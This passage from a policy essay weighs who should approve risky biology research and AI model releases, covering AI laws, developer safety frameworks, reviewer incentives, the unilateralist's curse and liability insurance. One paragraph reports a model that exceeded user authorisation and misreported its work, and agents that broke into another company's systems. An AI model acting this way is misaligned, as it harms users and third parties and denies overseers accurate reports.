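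California can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes the company's promises legally binding, though the company still writes them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy the California law. Under it, OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The pledge to halt development at the Critical level is in the separate Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, so California may be unable to enforce that pledge.

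The European Union has a stronger power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that does not comply. But the developer does not need the Commission's permission to release the model in the first place.

All of these laws target the biggest developers of general-purpose models. New York's threshold is annual revenue of more than $500 million, far more than a non-profit like the Arc Institute earns. So a specialised biological model may face less outside oversight than a general-purpose chatbot.

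Managed access is a compromise between open release and refusal, in which somebody checks who wants to use a model and for what. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) shows that OpenAI does this itself for its life-science model. The arrangement resembles the Dutch licence of 2012 that let a small circle of health experts discuss the bird flu findings, except that the company selling the model chooses who gets access. A public body could choose instead, but it would need enough staff to avoid delaying ordinary research.

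### Speed, knowledge and money

Developers have two good arguments for keeping the decision. They know their models best, since they can study unreleased versions and see how people use the released ones. They also work much faster than government reviewers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days apart. The new federal review body for DGOF research will have 90 days to assess a project, and a model review that took that long would still be under way when the next model came out.

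Developers can also block their own releases. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal tests, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. Cancelling a flagship product weeks before launch costs far more than the refusals most university committees make.

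It is weak evidence about biological risk, though. Customers don't want a model that misleads them about its work, so safety and commercial interest coincided in this case. If a company's model helped an attacker, most of the harm would fall on strangers, as it would if a university started a pandemic. OpenAI was also under scrutiny at the time because its agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

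Competition makes the conflict of interest worse. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

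Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind also considers what rival models can do when it decides whether its own would add much risk.

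Anthropic's argument may be correct for a single company, but it also strongly supports an outside rule that binds every company. Anthropic accepts this and writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. This would be close to licensing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, which would improve testing but not necessarily let the testers block a release.

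The arguments from speed and knowledge support letting developers run the tests and design the safeguards, but they give much less support for letting developers have the final say. SecureBio reported a significant problem within four days of getting access, so an outside reviewer working alongside the developer can keep up. A public body with the same early access and the power to delay a release would burden developers little when it found nothing wrong. It would also need authority over universities and non-profits, because they can publish biological design models that the state laws do not cover.

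## Why reviewers approve almost everything or refuse too much, and what could correct them

Universities, funding agencies and AI developers all judge work that benefits them, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. Giving the decision to an outsider removes that conflict of interest but can create the opposite problem, because a reviewer who gains nothing from research has little reason to allow it. Even honest reviewers can therefore approve too much or refuse too much.

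### Two projects, three verdicts

Suppose an escape from a laboratory would do society 10,000 units of harm, and each of two projects is worth 3 units to society. Project A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an escape, and project B has a 1 in 100 chance. The university proposing the work gains 1 unit from the grant but would bear only 10 units of the harm from an escape. An outside reviewer gets no credit if a project goes well and 100 units of blame if something escapes.

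The sums below take each party's gain and subtract its share of the loss, multiplied by the chance of an escape.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 3 − 10,000/10,000 = +2 | 3 − 10,000/100 = −97 |
| University | 1 − 10/10,000 = +0.999 | 1 − 10/100 = +0.9 |
| Reviewer | 0 − 100/10,000 = −0.01 | 0 − 100/100 = −1 |

Society should allow project A and stop project B. The university gains from both, so it approves both. The reviewer loses by approving either and neither gains nor loses by refusing, so the reviewer refuses both.

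Real reviewers have consciences and professional pride, and few of them make calculations like this. But the example shows the direction of the pressure and how much of it a reform would have to remove. The university would refuse B if it had to bear more than 100 units of the loss. If it had to bear all 10,000, however, it would have no reason to prefer A to doing nothing, because it gets only a third of the benefit. The reviewer would need only a small credit for each approval, anywhere between 0.01 and 1 unit, to allow A and still refuse B.

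### Why experience does not correct them

Disasters are too rare to teach reviewers much. If a reviewer approved 20 projects as dangerous as B, there would be an 82% chance that nothing escaped (0.99²⁰). For 20 projects like A, the chance would be 99.8%. A reckless reviewer and a careful one would probably both see no escapes, and the reckless one might take that as proof of good judgement.

Reviewers learn even less from wrong refusals, because no one sees the benefits that were lost. Regulators also get little feedback on their own rules. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on the select agent regulations, points out that no mechanism exists for evaluating how well the regulations reduce the risk of misuse.

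Choosing better experts does not fully solve this. They may do similar research themselves, as Michael Osterholm complained after the NSABB's 2012 meeting, or may one day need the applicant's support. Journals draw their editors and referees from the same community. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a 2012 survey of 127 life sciences journals, none of which reported ever refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds. Dangerous papers are rare, so the journals may not have been careless, but the survey suggests that scientists seldom stop each other at publication.

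Outsiders without those ties may not know which alarming-sounding experiments are routine, and reviewers who can't tell routine experiments from dangerous ones will find it safest to refuse both.

### When one yes or one no is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any member of a group can act alone, the group can make bad decisions even if everyone in it is unbiased and cares only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

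In their model, each person estimates a project's value, and the estimate is the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true value is −1, so the project should not go ahead. One person has about a 16% chance of overestimating it so badly that it looks worthwhile. If several people judge independently and a single yes is enough, the chance that the project goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is that 16% and *N* is the number of people:

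- two people: 29%
- four people: 50%
- five people: 58%
- ten people: 82%

The most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done this but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Scientists can take a refused proposal to another funder or a rejected paper to another journal, so the most lenient funder or journal effectively decides whether the work goes ahead or gets published, even if most of them are sensible.

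The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one person can block a project. If a project's true value is +1 and four reviewers must all agree, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 50%. An American scientist with a federal grant faces something like this, since the biosafety committee, the university's leaders and the funding agency can each stop the work. Another veto would stop some dangerous projects and some good ones. Both failures can therefore occur in the same country, where several bodies can block a safe project that needs public money while a dangerous one goes ahead on private money.

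Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. People who could act can share their information, or become more cautious when they know that others face the same choice. They can also hold a majority vote and accept the result, which works well in the model because the middle estimate is usually close to the truth. A vote works less well if the voters share a bias, as a panel of virologists might. A national vote also doesn't bind other countries, so if scientists everywhere defer to their own national laws, the most permissive country effectively decides.

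The authors acknowledge that much progress has come from people who ignored their peers, which counts against their advice. If Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, he would probably not have leaked them. The authors reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that science now rewards boldness. For dual-use biology, a stronger reply is that nobody can recall a virus once it has started to spread, whereas other people can often correct a maverick's mistakes in other fields.

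### What over-caution has cost

Most of the evidence on how much caution holds back biology research comes from the American select agent rules, which Congress tightened after the 2001 anthrax letters. A team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. Morse (2015) gives the figures in *Pathogen Security*, including those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover.

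| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research became more expensive even where the rules did not apply. After adjusting for that increase, the cost per paper rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The rules probably caused some of this rise, but Morse explains why they cannot account for all of it. The study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and studying them in high containment. Funding also grew quickly after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend it less efficiently.

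The numbers of papers and researchers rose under the rules, but scientists described delays. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that it took her about a month in 1998 to get clearance for a level 4 laboratory. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even a level 3 laboratory for training. Her team had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier. The Army's own rules, stricter than the national ones, contributed to these delays.

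Other burdens are harder to count. In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) heard from laboratories that had cut training places and about institutions that had given up select agent research. They found little or no numerical data on such indirect effects and could not tell how common they were. They also pointed out that the time a review policy takes depends on how many proposals somebody has to check, not on how many turn out to be dangerous. A system that requires a signed statement about every grant could therefore take up a lot of time even if few proposals are dangerous.

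Morse cites a survey in which 93.4% of investigators agreed that somebody should regulate these organisms.

Stricter safety rules need not slow research much. In 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, suffered fatal burns in a chemistry laboratory. The university system responded with more inspections and training and tighter procedures. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) studied 592 of the system's chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017. It compared laboratories that did experiments with those that did only theoretical or computer work, which the new rules hardly affected. The experimental laboratories published about 3% fewer papers a year than they otherwise would have, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

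The chemists' rules may have burdened them so little because they did not have to wait for an outsider's permission before each project. The select agent rules, by contrast, required background checks and approval before people could start, and scientists complained most about the waiting and the paperwork.

Two critics of medical ethics review estimated that delay in a large trial of heart attack treatments led to 6,538 deaths. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) examines their calculation. American doctors enrolled patients slowly because they had to obtain full written consent. The critics multiplied 19,633 eligible patients a month by a 5.6% reduction in deaths, 8 months of delay and the 75% of patients who would have received the treatment. These figures give about 6,600 deaths, and the published number presumably came from unrounded ones.

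Hunter makes three good objections. First, most of that delay came from asking patients for informed consent, which doctors should do whether or not a committee requires it. Second, the trial was unusually successful, and delaying a treatment that doesn't work causes no deaths. Third, scientists do other useful work while they wait. Reviews in New South Wales took an average of 77 days in 2012, and the researchers, not the committee, had the application for 32 of those days. The third objection weakens as delays grow, since scientists will find it much harder to fill the year or more that NIH's 2025 suspensions have lasted.

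Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, argues that delays from ethics review kill more people than the reviews protect, and cites a redesigned process that cut review time from 63 days to 18.8. That result shows that committees can avoid much of the delay, but it doesn't show how many people the delay kills. Silberman and Kahn, in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, concluded that review does burden research but that the evidence is too thin to measure how much. They made an exception for studies at several sites, which they judged likely to be burdened by multiple local reviews.

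The trade-off is clearest in drug regulation, where regulators can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does, and statisticians can estimate the chance of each. The usual American standard limits the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would do patients the least total harm, given how deadly each disease is. The best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it at an advanced stage, and 1.2% for prostate cancer. A 2017 version by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, under the same title, gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

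So a single standard was far too strict for one disease and too lax for another. The same can happen in biology if reviewers treat every experiment on drug resistance alike. But the high tolerance for risk in the pancreatic cancer case should not carry over, because bystanders to an experiment, unlike a dying patient offered a doubtful drug, cannot choose whether to take the risk.

### Making refusal and delay cost something

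Deadlines, published reasons and appeals all put some pressure on the reviewer who finds it safest to say no.

A deadline can stop reviewers from refusing a project by never deciding, but rushed reviewers make mistakes. Bioethics Today's *The value of lives lost and extended* reports an estimate by two University of Chicago economists of the effects of faster American drug reviews. They valued the benefit at $18 billion to $31 billion and the harm, 55,600 lost years of life, at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The benefit was larger on those figures, but a regulator can withdraw a bad drug, and dangerous research may be harder to undo. What happens when the deadline passes matters at least as much as its length. If the project then goes ahead automatically, an overloaded panel will let unsafe work through. If it stays blocked, reviewers can still refuse it by not deciding. Sending late cases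 to a second panel would avoid both problems, provided someone pays for that panel.

Publishing a panel's reasons lets outsiders see whether it weighed the benefits or only listed dangers. It can also reveal a dangerous method or expose reviewers to threats like those HHS officials reported. Publishing reasons only for approvals could make reviewers more likely to refuse, since their names would be attached to any resulting disaster but not to a vaccine that a refusal prevented. It would be better to publish reasons for both approvals and refusals, under the panel's name, with sensitive passages removed when necessary.

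An appeal lets a scientist challenge a wrong refusal, but it may come too late to help. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes a study of critically ill patients that sought approval in 18 countries. The median wait was a month and a half. In Hungary, the committee first refused, and the appeal and resubmission stretched the process to more than two years. By then the researchers could no longer recruit hospitals there.

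Appeals are also one-sided, because applicants can contest a refusal but the people an approval puts at risk usually don't know about it. A panel that dislikes being overturned will therefore lean towards approval. Letting a dissenting member or the university's biosafety officer appeal an approval would restore some balance, though it would add another possible veto.

### Checking decisions without waiting for a disaster

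Random audits give reviewers some of the feedback that accidents are too rare to provide. Suppose a panel wrongly approved 20 projects like B. On average, those projects would cause 0.2 escapes, so there would probably be no accident to reveal the mistakes. If a second panel re-examined a random quarter of the approvals, it would see about five of the 20. It should re-examine some refusals too, or the first panel will learn only to be stricter.

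An audit shows only whether two panels agree. If all their members come from the same field, both panels may make the same mistake, so the second needs some members from other fields, such as accident investigation. Inspections need not be very disruptive. Galasso and colleagues cite an experimental study in which tougher workplace safety inspections had no significant effect on companies' productivity.

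Planted test proposals can reveal reviewers' mistakes because the people who write them know the right answer. In GAO's 2009 undercover test, one of three commercial ethics boards approved a fictitious, dangerous study. A similar test of biosafety reviewers could mix obviously unacceptable projects with safe ones that sound frightening, to measure how often reviewers approve the former and refuse the latter. A panel that approves half of all bad projects has a 97% chance of approving at least one in five tests with bad projects. For a panel that approves a tenth of them, the chance is only 41%. A handful of tests would therefore expose a panel that approves almost everything but would often miss a mediocre one.

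Testing reviewers with fake proposals also raises practical problems. The experts on dangerous viruses mostly know each other and would notice an invented colleague, so a real scientist would have to agree to submit the proposal. Tests take reviewers' time away from genuine applications, and reviewers may resent being tested. A convincing plan for a very dangerous experiment is also itself a hazard. Testers could reduce that danger by proposing ordinary science and planting errors in the safety plan, such as the wrong containment level. This would test whether reviewers read carefully, but not whether they can recognise a dangerous idea.

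Fees can also bias reviews, because a client who dislikes a decision can go elsewhere next time, even where reviewers' pay doesn't depend on the decision, as at the commercial reviewer Advarra. It would be fairer for institutions to pay into a common fund, and for a regulator to assign the reviewers and pay them from it. The objection is that reviewers with guaranteed work have less reason to be quick or helpful. Publishing how long each one takes would help with speed, and audits would help with quality.

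### Making funders pay for the risk

All these remedies try to improve the reviewer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues instead propose that an expert estimate a project's expected harm in money, and that the funder pay that amount on top of the grant. Scientists would still judge the scientific benefits, which nobody knows how to measure, and risk specialists would judge the risk.

In the invented example, project A would carry a charge of 1 unit and project B a charge of 100. A funder that values each project at 3 units would pay for A and turn down B, without anyone having to veto it. Because the funder weighs the whole benefit against the whole risk, it avoids the over-caution of a university that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit.

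One of the proposal's two versions would make laboratories legally liable for any accident they cause, even without negligence, and require them to insure against it. Farquhar and colleagues cite the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak from Pirbright, after which nobody could seek damages because nobody could show which party had been negligent. Insurers would have a financial reason to estimate the risk correctly, and laboratories could earn lower premiums by improving safety.

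The biggest objection is that no insurer could pay for a pandemic. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the law might have to cap liability, and they think a large enough cap would still make laboratories more careful. For pandemic risk this seems too hopeful, because the premium would reflect the chance of a pandemic but almost none of the damage. With a $1 billion cap, the insurer would expect to pay out about $180 a year on Lynn Klotz's estimate that a bird flu laboratory would start a pandemic once in 5.6 million years. On the much higher estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, it would expect to pay out $100,000 to $1 million a year.

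Insurance has other problems. If premiums rise after an accident, laboratories have a reason to hide accidents, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases. That would remove the reason to hide them, but a careless laboratory would then pay no more than a careful one with the same equipment. Insured laboratories may also take more risks unless they have to pay a substantial part of each claim themselves. And if a terrorist used a published method, a court would struggle to decide which paper had helped.

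The other version avoids the cap and the courts. A public body would estimate the risk of each kind of project and charge for it in advance. It could include misuse, because nobody would have to prove afterwards whose research was to blame. But officials have no profit at stake, and scientists or politicians could press them to choose convenient figures. The disputed estimates for bird flu research leave plenty of room for that. At an illustrative $10 million per life, the yearly charge for one laboratory would be:

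- at most about $27,000, using Ron Fouchier's estimate of the chance that an infection spreads and assuming 90 million deaths if it does
- about $164 million, using Klotz's figures
- at least $20 billion, using Lipsitch and Inglesby's

The first is a minor expense and the other two amount to a ban. A price can't settle a disagreement that large, but it does give outsiders a figure to challenge, as a numerical limit on risk does. The charge would work best where the estimates are closer together, such as for accidents with known animal diseases, since past outbreaks show what an escape costs.

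A country that charged for risk might also push research abroad, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many scientists to prefer staying at leading laboratories. They suggest that top journals could require proof of insurance. Editors could check this much more easily than they could judge whether a paper is dangerous, but a company that doesn't intend to publish could ignore the requirement. A charge added to public grants wouldn't affect such a company either. Compulsory insurance could, if the law applied to every laboratory that handles dangerous organisms. It may therefore be worth having for ordinary accidents, even though it can't put a realistic price on a pandemic.
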